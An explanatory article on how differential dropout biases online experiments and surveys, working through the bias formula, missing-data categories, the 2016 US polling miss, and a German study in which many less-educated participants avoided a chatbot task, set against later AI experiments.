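# Differential attrition in online AI experiments: do less-educated people drop out, and does it bias feedback and safety evaluations?

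## How dropout biases a result

Attrition is the loss of participants after they have entered a study. For example, someone signs up, meets a tedious or confusing task, and closes the browser tab. Researchers then compute their result from the people who stayed. If those who left would have answered differently, the result is wrong, and this error is called attrition bias. Clinical trials have always had this problem, but online studies tend to have it worse because quitting takes one click and forfeits only a small fee. Up to half of published studies in psychology and other social sciences recruit participants from marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people do small online tasks for pay, according to *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (2023).

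AI developers depend on much the same kind of participant. To train a chatbot, they collect preference ratings, which are people's judgements of which response is better, or how good one is. They fit a reward model to these ratings to predict which responses people will prefer, and use its predictions to steer the chatbot's training. In red teaming, they ask people to try to make a system behave badly, so as to find its faults. They also collect safety ratings, in which people judge whether a response is harmful or acceptable, and use them to train filters and score models. In user studies, developers or outside researchers give some people an AI assistant and others none, and compare how the two groups do. In all of this work, the developer wants to learn about a particular group of people, the target population, and some of them stop before the end. In a 2023 German experiment, about half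 of the people told to use an AI search assistant quit or failed to comply.

### Who leaves, and when

Attrition is the loss of participants after they have joined a study. Survey researchers use a related term, *nonresponse*, for people who are invited but never take part, or who skip a given question. Attrition is *differential* when an experiment's arms, the groups it compares, lose people at different rates. The experimenter assigns people to arms at random so that the arms start out alike. Attrition is *selective* when the people who leave differ from those who stay in ways that matter to the outcome.

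Unequal dropout rates and selective dropout can each occur without the other. If a faulty web page crashes for a random third of the people in one arm, attrition is differential, but its only harm is a smaller sample. If a tenth of each arm leaves and all of those who leave are impatient, the dropout rates match, but the study has still lost its impatient people.

Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate argue in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (2023) that it also matters when people drop out. People who leave before the treatment (whatever the experimenter does to only one arm) have had no reason to quit one arm rather than the other, so the arms stay comparable, though the study describes a narrower set of people. People who leave afterwards may be leaving because of the treatment.

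Lo and colleagues sort participants into four types by whether they would supply an outcome in both arms, neither arm, only the treated arm, or only the untreated arm. Researchers can't observe a person's type because each person sees only one arm. The bias comes from the last two types, who would finish one arm but quit the other. A hard or dull task in one arm can easily cause this pattern.

Researchers often don't discuss attrition in their papers. Lo and colleagues reviewed all 131 experimental articles that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published from 2014 to 2021. The journal's own reporting standards recommend discussing attrition, but 60% of the articles didn't mention it. Thirty-three articles reported some attrition, and three of those clearly analysed and accounted for it.

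### A false finding about guns

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, ran standard social-psychology experiments online and counted the people who quit. In the first of their four studies, attrition ranged from 30% to 50%. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* reports that unpaid volunteers drop out too, with a mean attrition rate of 22.5% across one volunteer laboratory's studies. Zhou and Fishbach then looked for false conclusions that dropout like that in their own study could produce.

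*Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* (Collins) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked everyone again. In the writing group, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody quit the control group, which had nothing to write. Because so many opponents had left, writing an explanation appeared to make participants more favourable to gun restrictions. This false effect is easy to believe, since people might soften when they have to justify themselves.

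The same series deliberately produced other implausible results. Participants asked to imagine applying eyeliner weighed about 23 pounds less than those asked to imagine applying aftershave. Many people had quit on seeing the task, and women made up 43% of those who stayed in the eyeliner group, compared with 30% in the aftershave group. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole weight gap. If American men weigh roughly 30 pounds more than American women on average, a 13-point difference in the share of women changes the mean by only about 4 pounds, so those who stayed must have differed in other ways too, or chance contributed. In another comparison, participants who recalled a few happy events found it harder than those who recalled many, presumably because the people who struggled to recall many had quit.

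A made-up version of the gun study, with rounder numbers, shows how dropout can bias a result. Each arm starts with 50 people who support gun control and 50 who oppose it. Nobody leaves the control arm, so support there stays at 50%. In the writing arm, 30 opponents and 6 supporters drop out, which leaves 20 opponents and 44 supporters. Support among those who remain is 44 out of 64, or 69%. The writing task therefore appears to raise support by 19 percentage points, even though nobody changed their mind.

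### The size of the bias

The average over everyone who started is a weighted average of the stayers' mean and the leavers' mean, with the two shares as weights. Subtract it from the stayers' mean, and what remains is the bias:

bias = share missing × (mean of stayers − mean of leavers)

In the toy example, the share missing is 0.36, and support is 68.75% among the stayers and 16.67% (6 out of 36) among the leavers. Multiplying 0.36 by the gap of 52.08 points gives a bias of 18.75 points. If the 36 leavers had split 18 to 18, support among the stayers would have been 32 out of 64, or 50%, and losing over a third of the arm would not have biased the estimate. Researchers can therefore infer very little about the bias from the dropout rate alone. They also need to know the gap, and usually don't, because the leavers' answers are missing.

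A more general form does without the sharp division into stayers and leavers. Give each person a response propensity p, the probability that this person supplies the data, and an outcome y, and write p̄ and ȳ for the averages of p and y over everyone who started. Each person turns up among the stayers with probability p, so the mean that the researchers can expect to see is the sum of p × y over all the people divided by the sum of p. (This is an approximation that gets better as the sample grows.) Dividing top and bottom by the number of people turns it into the average of p × y, divided by p̄. Now subtract the true mean ȳ:

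bias = (average of p × y − p̄ × ȳ) / p̄ = Cov(p, y) / p̄

The numerator is a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the toy example, supporters stay with probability 0.88 and opponents with probability 0.40, and the average propensity is 0.64. If support is scored as 1 and opposition as 0, the covariance is 0.44 − 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.12. Dividing this by the average propensity of 0.64 gives 0.1875, the same 18.75 points as before.

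The covariance of p and y is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, so bias requires that people differ in how likely they are to leave and that this likelihood be correlated with the outcome. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the standard deviation of p is zero and so is the bias, however many people leave. Similarly, if impatient people quit more often but are as tall as everyone else on average, their leaving doesn't bias an estimate of average height.

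Whether dropout biases a result therefore depends on the question being studied, and the same departures can badly distort the result for one questionnaire item without affecting the next.

### What the dropout depends on

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, using a scheme that originated with Donald Rubin. *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials* (Bell, Kenward and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the scheme with medical trials that track patients' quality of life.

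Data are *missing completely at random* when dropout has nothing to do with the patient, as when a staff member forgets to hand out the questionnaire. They are *missing at random* when dropout depends only on things the researchers have measured. For example, patients who start with a low quality of life may leave more often, but among patients with the same starting score, those who leave would have fared like those who stay. Despite the name, such dropout can be far from random in the ordinary sense. Data are *missing not at random* when those who leave differ from those who stay even after the researchers account for every measured trait, as when a patient becomes too ill to fill in the form and no earlier record shows it.

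The toy gun study shows why the middle case, missing at random, is easier to correct. If the experimenters had asked for each person's position at the start, they could have compared supporters with supporters and opponents with opponents and found that neither group had moved. The false effect would have disappeared. If they had asked only at the end, the same people would have left for the same reasons, but the experimenters could not have detected the bias from the data. Whether dropout counts as missing at random therefore depends partly on what researchers record beforehand. Bell and colleagues note that the data under analysis cannot usually separate missing at random from missing not at random, so researchers generally cannot tell from their data whether they recorded enough.

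### Why equal dropout does not guarantee safety

An experiment estimates an effect by subtracting the mean of one arm from the mean of the other. Each mean carries its own bias, so the subtraction gives:

estimated effect = true effect + (bias in the treated arm − bias in the control arm)

If dropout biases the average outcome in both arms of an experiment by the same amount, the biases cancel when the arms are compared. An experiment can therefore still estimate a treatment effect accurately after heavy dropout that would badly bias a survey of the same people. But checking that both arms lost people at the same rate doesn't show that the biases are equal, because each arm's bias also depends on how much the outcomes of those who left differ from the outcomes of those who stayed.

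Dropout can create a false effect even when both arms lose the same number of people. In the earlier example, each arm starts with 50 supporters and 50 opponents of gun control. If the task in one arm annoys 20 opponents into leaving and the task in the other annoys 20 supporters into leaving, the first arm ends with 50 supporters out of 80 (62.5%) and the second with 30 out of 80 (37.5%). The false effect is 25 points, larger than when the dropout rates were unequal.

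Bell and colleagues showed this by simulating 10,000 trials of 200 patients each, with a known treatment effect on quality of life, and then deleting patients in various patterns. In one set of runs, 30% of patients left each arm. When patients with poor scores left both arms, a plain comparison of those who finished got the effect right on average. When treated patients left while doing well and untreated patients left while doing badly, the same comparison underestimated the effect by 60% if dropout depended on data the researchers had recorded, and by 80% if it depended on data they had not (missing not at random). Losing 20% of one arm and 40% of the other completely at random caused no bias. A regression model that used each patient's earlier scores eliminated the 60% error, but its estimate was still 40% too low when data were missing not at random.

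Equal dropout rates can be reassuring under an extra assumption, such as that the treatment may cause people to leave but never persuades anyone to stay. Equal rates would then mean that the treatment had driven nobody out, and that the same sort of people remained in both arms. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) concludes that, in general, equal rates protect a comparison only under additional assumptions, and that unequal rates need not bias it. Yet in the paper's review of 96 field experiments in economics, researchers tested whether the arms had lost people at different rates more often (79%) than they tested whether the people remaining in each arm were still similar across arms (61%).

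Ghanem and colleagues also distinguish the effect on the people who stayed from the effect on everyone who entered. These can differ even when the stayers in each arm are fully comparable. Suppose a piece of software raises test scores by 10 points for confident computer users and does nothing for the rest, and each group makes up half of the sample. If all the unconfident users quit both arms, the experiment correctly finds a gain of 10 points for the stayers, but the average gain for everyone who started is 5 points. Applying the 10-point result to everyone who started would therefore overstate the effect, even though the randomisation was sound.

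Unequal dropout can still bias a result in practice. A large difference in dropout rates between randomly assigned arms is good evidence that something in one arm drove people away, and people's reasons for leaving a task are usually related to who they are. Not every online experiment has this problem. *Conducting interactive experiments online* describes a group experiment run with and without the option to punish other players, and dropout rates did not vary with the condition.

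### When the careful people leave

The trait that links dropout to the outcome can be something other than an opinion or a demographic characteristic. In *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, the behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tried to replicate a finding that people who feel resources are scarce rely less on price when they judge a product's quality. One group wrote about three occasions when resources had been scarce, and the other wrote about three things they had done last week. Both groups then rated the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices alone. The finding replicated at about a third of its original size (0.15 standard deviations against 0.42), but far more people had quit the scarcity task than the other writing task.

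Simmons then read all the written answers and found that 23.4% of the people in the scarcity arm had ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% in the control arm. The two bloggers suggest that an honest participant who can't think of three episodes of scarcity gives up, while someone who only wants the payment types anything and carries on. Careless participants' ratings of the monitors' quality also follow price only loosely, so an arm with more of these participants shows a weaker link between price and quality. There was no sign of the effect among participants who had followed the instructions.

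The original researchers replied that the share of poor answers had not differed between the arms in their data. Joe and Leif called the matter inconclusive, which seems fair. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is hard to detect because an arm that has lost its conscientious participants can look normal on age, sex and education.

Differential dropout is also hard to eliminate. Zhou and Fishbach offered what they called a partial remedy. By Collins's account, they cut dropout in half by telling people in advance how much it matters not to quit midway and having them write out a sentence promising to answer open-ended questions. Joe and Leif tried a harsher method in a study of 2,101 people. Before assigning anyone to an arm, they warned half of the participants about an onerous vowel-counting task, asked whether they still wanted to go on, and made them do it. Total dropout fell dramatically,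 but the difference between the arms remained.

### Response rates and the polls of 2016

Surveys with more people missing are not necessarily more biased, according to a National Academies review of survey nonresponse. The review cites a 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies by Groves and Peytcheva, which found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its nonresponse bias. Many survey researchers had long treated the response rate as a measure of quality, but raising it through more training, more calls and more control over the fieldwork does not necessarily reduce bias.

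The formula suggests why. It divides the covariance by the average propensity, so a lower response rate increases the bias if the covariance stays the same. But when very few people respond, all the propensities are small and differ little in absolute terms, so the covariance can be tiny too. The bias depends on how much propensities vary relative to their average and how closely that variation follows the outcome, and the response rate measures neither.

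Even the most rigorous American election polls in 2016 had response rates in single digits, but some were much more accurate than others. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) is the standard post-mortem, written by a committee that the American Association for Public Opinion Research convened. It reports that national polls put Hillary Clinton 3.2 points ahead in the popular vote, which she won by 2.1, a small error by historical standards. Many state polls did much worse, and underestimated support for Donald Trump in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which decided the election.

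One reason was education. People with more schooling are more likely to answer surveys, so nearly every poll contains too many graduates. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which counts each answer from an under-represented group as more than one person and each answer from an over-represented group as less than one. But many had never weighted by education, and for years this did little harm. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to how the vote varied with education. In 2012 both the least and the most educated voters strongly favored Barack Obama, while people in the middle split about evenly. The extra people with postgraduate degrees therefore happened to vote much like the missing people who had left school early. In terms of the formula, propensity rose with education while support for the Democrat fell and then rose again, so their covariance was near zero. In 2016 support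 for Clinton rose more or less steadily with education, so the same skew in who responded now biased the polls.

Two pollsters later reweighted their 2016 polls by education. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had Clinton ahead by 11 points in New Hampshire, which she won by 0.4, and reweighting turned that lead into a tie. Michigan State University's poll had her ahead by 17 points in Michigan, which she lost by 0.2, and reweighting reduced the lead to 10. Much of the remaining error in Michigan probably reflects timing, since most of the interviews took place before mid-October and voters who decided in the last week favoured Trump.

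Education weighting was also scarcest where it would have mattered most. Kennedy and colleagues looked at each pollster's final poll in the last two weeks of the campaign, and assumed that polls which did not disclose their weights had not used education:

| Final polls in | Number of polls | Share that weighted for education |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 | 18% |
| Wisconsin | 11 | 27% |
| North Carolina | 14 | 29% |
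| Florida | 16 | 31% |
| Pennsylvania | 18 | 33% |
| Ohio | 11 | 36% |
| The whole country | 21 | 52% |

Education does not explain the whole polling miss. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and in Wisconsin they went for Trump by nearly 30 points. No weighting of earlier interviews could have caught that. Weighting for education also showed no clear benefit in online polls of volunteers. Kennedy and colleagues compared five such pollsters across the same seven contests and found that the three that weighted for education had about the same errors as the two that did not. They call this a crude test, since the five differed in other ways. Still, it is the comparison closest to a paid online study, and it does not support the idea that correcting the share of graduates is enough to correct the result.

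Pew Research Center reported in August 2020 that many pollsters had nevertheless added an education adjustment since 2016. Andrew Smith, the New Hampshire poll's director, told PolitiFact that education "had never been an issue" and that his centre would have to include it from then on. The adjustment assumes that data are missing at random. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it works as long as the less educated people who answer resemble those who don't.

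## The German experiment in which half avoided the AI task

*Opting out of generative AI* (Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski, 2026) reports a German experiment in which less educated people answered a first survey, came back for a second, and left in large numbers only when they learned that they had to consult a chatbot. By contrast, most of the less educated people missing from the 2016 polls had never answered them. The paper came out of a different study that went wrong.

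### How the study came about

The University of Konstanz's *Inequities in Online Information Seeking for Making Policy Judgments* examined how people use the web to form opinions on policy, and whether those who usually take little interest in politics would seek out and absorb facts if given a reason to. Bilendi, a market research company, supplied participants from its online panel, a pool of people who sign up for paid studies. All lived in Germany and were between 25 and 64. They filled in a first survey in August 2023, and 1,636 of them entered the experiment between 5 and 13 September.

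Participants first answered questions about chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three tasks about Germany's renewable energy law. People in the control arm thought about the law's pros and cons and wrote down their opinion. People in the search arm looked the law up online and submitted the links they found. People in the AI arm followed a link to Perplexity, a conversational search assistant, asked it about the law, and pasted the link to the conversation into the survey. Perplexity ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time. The researchers chose it because it needed no account, cited current web pages and produced a link that participants could share.

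Bilendi soon warned the researchers that people were dropping out of the AI arm. The researchers removed a timer that had kept everyone in that arm on the task page for five minutes, but people kept leaving. They recruited extra participants to make up the numbers, which is why the AI arm is much larger than the others. They then studied the dropout itself, counting people as *avoiding* the task if they quit the survey during it or submitted something that was not a real attempt.

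| Arm | Entered | Avoided the task | Quit the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 458 | 77 (16.8%) | 8 (1.7%) |
| Search | 444 | 137 (30.9%) | 60 (13.5%) |
| AI | 734 | 374 (51.0%) | 374 (51.0%) |

In the AI arm, avoidance was highest among people with only elementary schooling or the equivalent, at about 74.4%. The 2025 preprint of *Opting Out of Generative AI*, which includes the appendices, reports 82 such people in that arm, so about 61 of them avoided the task. Because the group is so small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 64% to 83%. Among everyone else in the AI arm, 313 of 652 (48%) avoided the task. The least educated were much more likely to avoid it, but they made up only about a sixth of those who did.

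The paper reports that 374 of 734 people avoided the AI task, but in one place it gives 377 of 736, a difference too small to matter. A table comparing people who avoided the task with people who did it also swaps the two group sizes, listing 374 as doing the task and 360 as avoiding it. The table's percentages confirm that 374 people avoided it, as the text says. The table lists 207 previous chatbot users among those who did the task, or 57.5%, which is correct for a group of 360, and 113 among those who avoided it, or 30.2%, which is correct for a group of 374.

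### Three arms, three ways of avoiding

The avoidance rates of 16.8%, 30.9% and 51% measure somewhat different behaviours. In the control arm, nearly everyone who avoided the task typed something irrelevant and, presumably, carried on with the survey. In the search arm, 77 people gave no links or unrelated ones, and 60 quit. In the AI arm, the survey had a compulsory field for the Perplexity link, so anyone who couldn't or wouldn't supply a valid one had to quit.

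The combined rates are the fairer measure of how many people failed to do what the researchers asked, and the AI arm's rate is 20 points worse than the search arm's. Attrition in the strict sense was 1.7% in the control arm, 13.5% in the search arm and 51% in the AI arm. These rates are far more uneven than the headline suggests, but part of the difference comes from the form. About 15% of the control arm and 17% of the search arm stayed in the survey without doing the task properly. If another 17% of the AI arm would have typed arbitrary text had the form let them, then 34% quit for some other reason, compared with 13.5% in the search arm. The gap is still large by this rough estimate, though nobody can check the 17%.

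The compulsory field would also have changed who stayed. Careless people could bluff their way through the control and search arms, as some did in Joe and Leif's scarcity experiment, but not through the AI arm. Everyone had answered three attention checks before the task (such as an instruction to tick "strongly agree"), and people who failed them were more likely to avoid the task. The people left to give later answers would therefore have been more attentive in the AI arm than in the other two, which could bias a comparison even if education played no role.

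The timer is a less likely explanation. Avoidance in the AI arm did not fall after the researchers removed it and, if anything, rose. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that people who respond early to an invitation are more motivated than those who respond late. This is possible, but if the latecomers were simply less diligent, avoidance should have risen in the control arm too, and it didn't. The difference between the two arms' changes is statistically significant in the unweighted data (p = 0.038) but not with the paper's preferred weights (p = 0.15). Because the comparison is between earlier and later participants rather than randomly assigned groups, it provides little evidence about the timer's effect.

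The arms also differed in gender balance, with women making up 41.9% of the control arm and 51.4% of the search arm. An imbalance this large across the three arms would arise by chance about once in 90 experiments. Ulloa and colleagues attribute it either to chance or to an interaction between when participants arrived and which of them dropped out. They reweighted each arm to match the German population on age, gender and education, and the main results barely changed.

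### Is the education gap about AI?

Ulloa and colleagues compared the arms using logistic regression, which works in odds, here the number of people who avoided a task divided by the number who did it. The odds were 374/360, or 1.04, in the AI arm and 137/307, or 0.45, in the search arm, a ratio of 2.33. With the preferred weights, the ratio was 2.29 (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.99). The odds in the search arm were 2.25 times those in the control arm. Asking people to search the web instead of writing an opinion therefore raised the odds of avoidance by about the same factor as asking them to use a chatbot instead of searching the web.

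They then let the effect of education differ between arms. In the control arm, avoidance hardly varied with education. In the AI and search arms, it fell more steeply as education rose. The odds ratio comparing each arm's education trend with the control arm's was 0.34 for the AI arm (interval 0.17 to 0.68) and 0.36 for the search arm (0.16 to 0.80), where 1 would mean the same trend.

Less educated people were more likely to avoid both the chatbot and an ordinary web search, by practically the same amount. The published paper nonetheless describes a "steeper slope" in the AI arm and interprets it as a sign of an additional effect, probably tied to the technology's novelty. The preprint instead used the phrase "increased elevation", which fits the data better because more people avoided the AI task overall, while the education trend was much the same. In another model in the preprint's appendix,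 the search trend is even slightly steeper than the AI trend. Neither version reports a direct test of whether the two slopes differ.

The shape of the trends does favour the AI-specific reading. These ratios summarise straight-line trends, but the trend in the search arm isn't straight. The fitted coefficients imply that the three lowest education groups avoided the web search at fairly similar rates and that only university graduates avoided it much less. In the AI arm, avoidance fell with each step up in education, so the least educated stood out there but not in the search arm. This is weak evidence at best, because only 49 people in the search arm had the lowest level of education.

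Age may explain part of the education trend. When Ulloa and colleagues let the effects of age and gender differ between arms too, the education trend specific to the AI arm shrank by about 30%, and its p-value in the main weighting rose to 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Crossing that cut-off matters little, because it is only a convention and the p-value was 0.024 under the other weighting and 0.006 with no weights. But the search arm's education trend stayed significant in the same model (p = 0.025), so again the pattern is not distinctive to AI. Older people likewise avoided both online tasks more often, but not the control task.

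Ulloa and colleagues concede that they could have made a similar argument about age. They chose education partly because policy can change it. They made that choice after seeing the dropout, and they present the first hypothesis as exploratory. The difference between the arms is too big to be explained by a late choice of hypothesis, but the timing is more of a concern for the decision to put education, rather than age, in the title.

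Of the three traits, only gender seems to be linked to avoiding the AI task in particular. In the model with all three traits, women had roughly twice the odds of men of avoiding the task in the AI arm, while the search arm showed no clear gender difference.

Two further analyses tested whether education still predicted avoidance once attitudes were included. The first was a structural equation model, which fits several linked regressions at once. It was based on UTAUT2, a standard theory of technology adoption in which people's expectations of a tool (whether it is useful, whether it is easy to use, whether others want them to use it) shape their intention to use it, which in turn shapes their behaviour. In this model, education's standardised association with avoidance was 0.23, compared with 0.32 for age, 0.22 for gender and 0.20 for previous chatbot use. The second was a LASSO regression,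 which shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. It kept education, age, gender and previous use under both settings tried.

So education is a robust predictor of who avoided the AI task. But both analyses modelled avoidance only in the AI arm, so they can't show whether education predicts avoidance of AI in particular or would have predicted avoidance of the web search just as robustly.

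The education gap in the search arm can also change. In another German experiment, *The Knowledge Gap in a High-Choice Media Environment*, Ulloa, Leonard and colleagues (2026) encouraged people with words or money to look up policy topics online, and tracked their browsers. Encouragement evened out how much people searched, but the knowledge gains went mainly to people who were already better educated or better informed.

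### Why people might have left

The least educated had less experience with chatbots. In the lowest of the four education groups 28.1% had ever used one, and the share rose to 30.6%, 44.0% and 60.8% in the groups above. They also expected chatbots to be harder to use, giving them 3.5 out of 7 for ease against 4.9 among graduates, and trusted them less, at 3.1 against 3.7. Each of these is a sensible reason to close the tab. If they explain avoidance of AI in particular, though, they should separate avoiders from finishers much more sharply in the AI arm than in the search arm. This is how the two groups compare:

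| Asked before the task | AI: did it | AI: avoided it | Search: did it | Search: avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot | 57.5% | 30.2% | 51.1% | 27.7% |
| Ease of using chatbots (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Trust in chatbots (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Previous chatbot use predicted who would avoid a web search almost as well as it predicted who would avoid the chatbot. Since people don't need experience with ChatGPT to use a search engine, chatbot use in 2023 was probably a marker of something broader, perhaps comfort with computers or patience with fiddly online tasks. The ease ratings are consistent with this, with a gap of exactly one point in both the chatbot and search arms. In the control arm, where people only had to write, avoiders and finishers had used chatbots at nearly the same rate.

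The gap in trust is more plausibly about AI, since it is 0.7 points in the AI arm and 0.4 in the search arm, and only the first is statistically clear. But the LASSO regression did not select trust under any weighting. Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* that LASSO can swap one predictor for another that explains much the same thing. Trust overlaps with optimism, which the regression kept, so the result is weaker evidence against a role for trust than it seems.

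The attitudes also do little to explain the education gap. In the preprint's appendix, education's link to avoidance is 0.26 in a model with demographic traits, attentiveness and the timer. Adding previous use, intentions and expectations lowers it only to 0.23. The questionnaire seems either to have left out most of what kept less educated people away or to have measured it too crudely.

The extra avoidance in the AI arm could mean that the task was awkward, but Ulloa and colleagues read it as reluctance to use AI. They argue that the AI task, which had illustrated instructions, took only a click, a question and a copied link, while the search task involved choosing among results and switching between browser tabs. They add that panel members often do similar tasks, and that the team tested the set-up beforehand, kept checking that it worked, and received no complaints. But they did not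 measure how difficult or frustrating participants found the task, which they list as a limitation. Only 37 of the 1,636 participants had ever used Perplexity, and only the AI arm had to copy a particular kind of link from an unfamiliar website before continuing. The lack of complaints is slightly reassuring, though people who give up on a small paid survey have little reason to report a problem.

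Besides distrust and difficulty, seeing no need for AI could explain why people avoided the task. This was the most common reason that Europeans who had not used generative AI gave in 2025 (39%, and around half in Germany), according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Another 8% cited lack of knowledge, and 4% cited privacy and security concerns. People in the experiment did have a reason to use the chatbot, since they lost their payment if they refused, but someone who sees no point in chatbots may still decide that the payment isn't worth the effort.

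Better educated people had more experience with generative AI in 2023, and they still did in 2025. Kacperski and colleagues tracked the browsers of 1,367 Germans from another Bilendi sample and found that 11.8% visited ChatGPT's website between December 2022 and October 2023. Younger and better educated people were more likely to visit. In 2025, 49% of people in the EU with a high level of education used generative AI tools, compared with 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or none, according to the European Commission's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*.

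### What the dropout did to the sample

How much of the least educated group survives in the data follows from a short calculation. A group's share of the finishers is its share of those who entered, multiplied by its own finishing rate and divided by the overall finishing rate. People with the lowest level of education were 11.7% of everyone in the experiment. In the AI arm about 25.6% of them finished, compared with 49% of all participants:

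share of finishers ≈ 0.117 × 0.256 / 0.49 ≈ 0.06

Less-educated participants therefore made up about 6% of the people who completed the AI task, compared with 18.9% of the German population. The 6% is an estimate that applies the AI arm's finishing rates to the whole sample's education mix. The AI arm's own counts give a similar figure, about 21 of 360 finishers, or 5.8%. The panel already under-represented this group before the task began, and the AI task then halved their remaining share. To restore them to their share of the population, a researcher would have to count each of those 21 people more than three times.

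The effect on an average may still be modest. If the least educated differ from everyone else by 20 percentage points on some question, cutting their share of the AI arm from 11.2% to 5.8% moves the arm's average by about one point. The change in previous chatbot users is a larger worry, because their share rose from 43.6% of the people who entered the AI arm to 57.5% of those who finished. A 20-point difference between users and non-users would move the average by almost three points. A difference that large is plausible in a study of what people think of an AI assistant.

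Both calculations assume, as the pollsters' education weights did, that the missing people would have answered like similar people who stayed. Most of the risk comes from this assumption. The 21 who finished were the quarter of their group willing and able to question a chatbot for a survey fee. They may have little in common with the 61 who left, in which case counting them three times would repeat the error.

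The paper doesn't report how dropout affected the original study's results on energy policy. But the attrition was severe, differed between arms, and varied with education, age, gender and experience, so it could bias a comparison of opinions. About 98% of one arm and 49% of another remained in the survey, so even Lee bounds, which give the lowest and highest effects that this kind of dropout allows, would probably be too wide to be very useful.

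The experiment also covered only one task, on one German panel, in one week of 2023, when fewer than half of the participants had ever used a chatbot. Ulloa and colleagues warn against generalising beyond that setting, and add that panel members tend to be more comfortable with technology and more motivated by money than the general public. Heavy dropout has continued since then. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,188 of the 1,802 people who completed the demographic questions finished the study. But some later AI experiments have not shown the German pattern, in which far more people dropped out of the AI arm than the others and the least educated were the most likely to leave.

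## Who has quit AI experiments since

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* is the closest later test of the German pattern. It describes an experiment in Argentina in late 2025. The researchers recruited people aged 25 to 45 from three survey panels and sorted them into two education groups: those who had completed more than half of a university degree or similar course, and those who had finished high school but had completed less than half of such a course or never started one. All participants were given the same office exercise. They received an email from an imaginary boss and a short report on a business with a problem, and were asked to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half the participants, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1 in a chat window on the same page.

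Of the 1,795 eligible people who entered, 1,174 (65%) finished. The researchers note that online survey experiments typically lose between 15% and somewhat above 30% of participants, and they attribute their own higher rate to the demanding exercise. The AI arm lost hardly more people than the other arm, and the less educated did not leave it in greater numbers:

| Share who finished | Without AI | With AI |
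|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 66% | 67% |
| More educated | 66% | 63% |
| Everyone | 66% | 64% |

These differences are well within chance (p = 0.37 for the two arms, 0.53 for the four groups), and the study was large enough to detect a gap like the German one. In the AI arm, the less educated dropped out about 4 percentage points less often than the more educated, though allowing for sampling error, their true dropout rate could be 2 or 3 points higher than that of the more educated. In the German AI arm, the least educated avoided the task 26 points more often than everyone else. Among the Argentine participants with the least schooling, whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, about 67% finished with AI and 65% without.

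One difference in design could still hide an education gap. Argentine participants who disliked AI could ignore the assistant and do the exercise alone, while German participants had to use the chatbot or quit. Of the 562 people who finished in the Argentine AI arm, 91 never used the assistant during the exercise (19% of the less educated finishers and 14% of the more educated). Adding them to the dropouts, which is closer to the German measure, means that 402 of the 873 people in the AI arm (46%) either left or finished without the assistant, compared with the 51% who avoided the AI task in Germany. The figure is about 46% in both education groups, so this measure doesn't show an education gap either.

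### People who never reached the experiment

The Argentine data can't show what people who left school early would have done, because the survey companies invited only people who had finished high school. Early school leavers were the kind of people who had avoided the German task most.

Participants also needed a computer, since the exercise didn't suit a phone. The companies invited 74,449 people, of whom 3,002 opened the study and 2,445 did so on a computer. After the consent form and demographic questions, 1,802 remained. The study lost 1,200 people between the first page and random assignment, nearly twice as many as it lost afterwards. According to the researchers, requiring a computer excluded slightly more of the less educated, who made up 44% of the final sample.

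These early losses leave the two arms comparable, but they affect what we can learn about dropout from the experiment. The computer rule may have excluded some people who would have quit, because less educated people who own a computer and use it for surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than those who have only a phone.

Two other things could have helped keep people in the Argentine study. The reward was unusually large, at up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards for roughly 20 minutes of work, which is more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage. AI had also become more familiar. Among those who finished, 68% of the less educated and 77% of the more educated had used it before, while 43.6% of the people who entered the German AI arm had ever used a chatbot. The Argentine researchers asked about previous use at the end of the study, so the answers are missing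 for everyone who quit, and we don't know whether newcomers to AI left more often, as they did in Germany.

### Experiments that lost almost nobody

Some other AI experiments have had far less dropout. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) analysed data from 4,927 American adults on Prolific, who rated how much they trusted answers to nine search queries. Every participant saw text from Google's AI-written search summaries, though one arm saw it presented as an ordinary search result. Nobody had to use a chatbot. The task took about 14 minutes and paid $2.40, and 2.62% of participants dropped out after being assigned to an arm.

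The highest rate, 4.24%, was in an arm whose AI answers came with clickable references. Its difference from the plain AI arm was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and Li and Aral attribute it to chance. They also report that education, age, gender, ethnicity, career, politics and previous AI use did not predict who left this arm, but the test was weak because only about 35 people left and the regression had 45 predictors. Still, with so few people missing, the bias can't be large. If those who left would have given trust ratings one point lower on the seven-point scale, their absence would raise the arm's average by only about 0.04 points.

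The sample is a bigger limitation. It matched the American population fairly well on gender and ethnicity and less closely on age, but two thirds had a college degree of some kind and only 0.67%, or about 33 people, had not finished high school. That is five or six people in each of the six arms, so the experiment can't show whether people like those who left the German study would have stayed.

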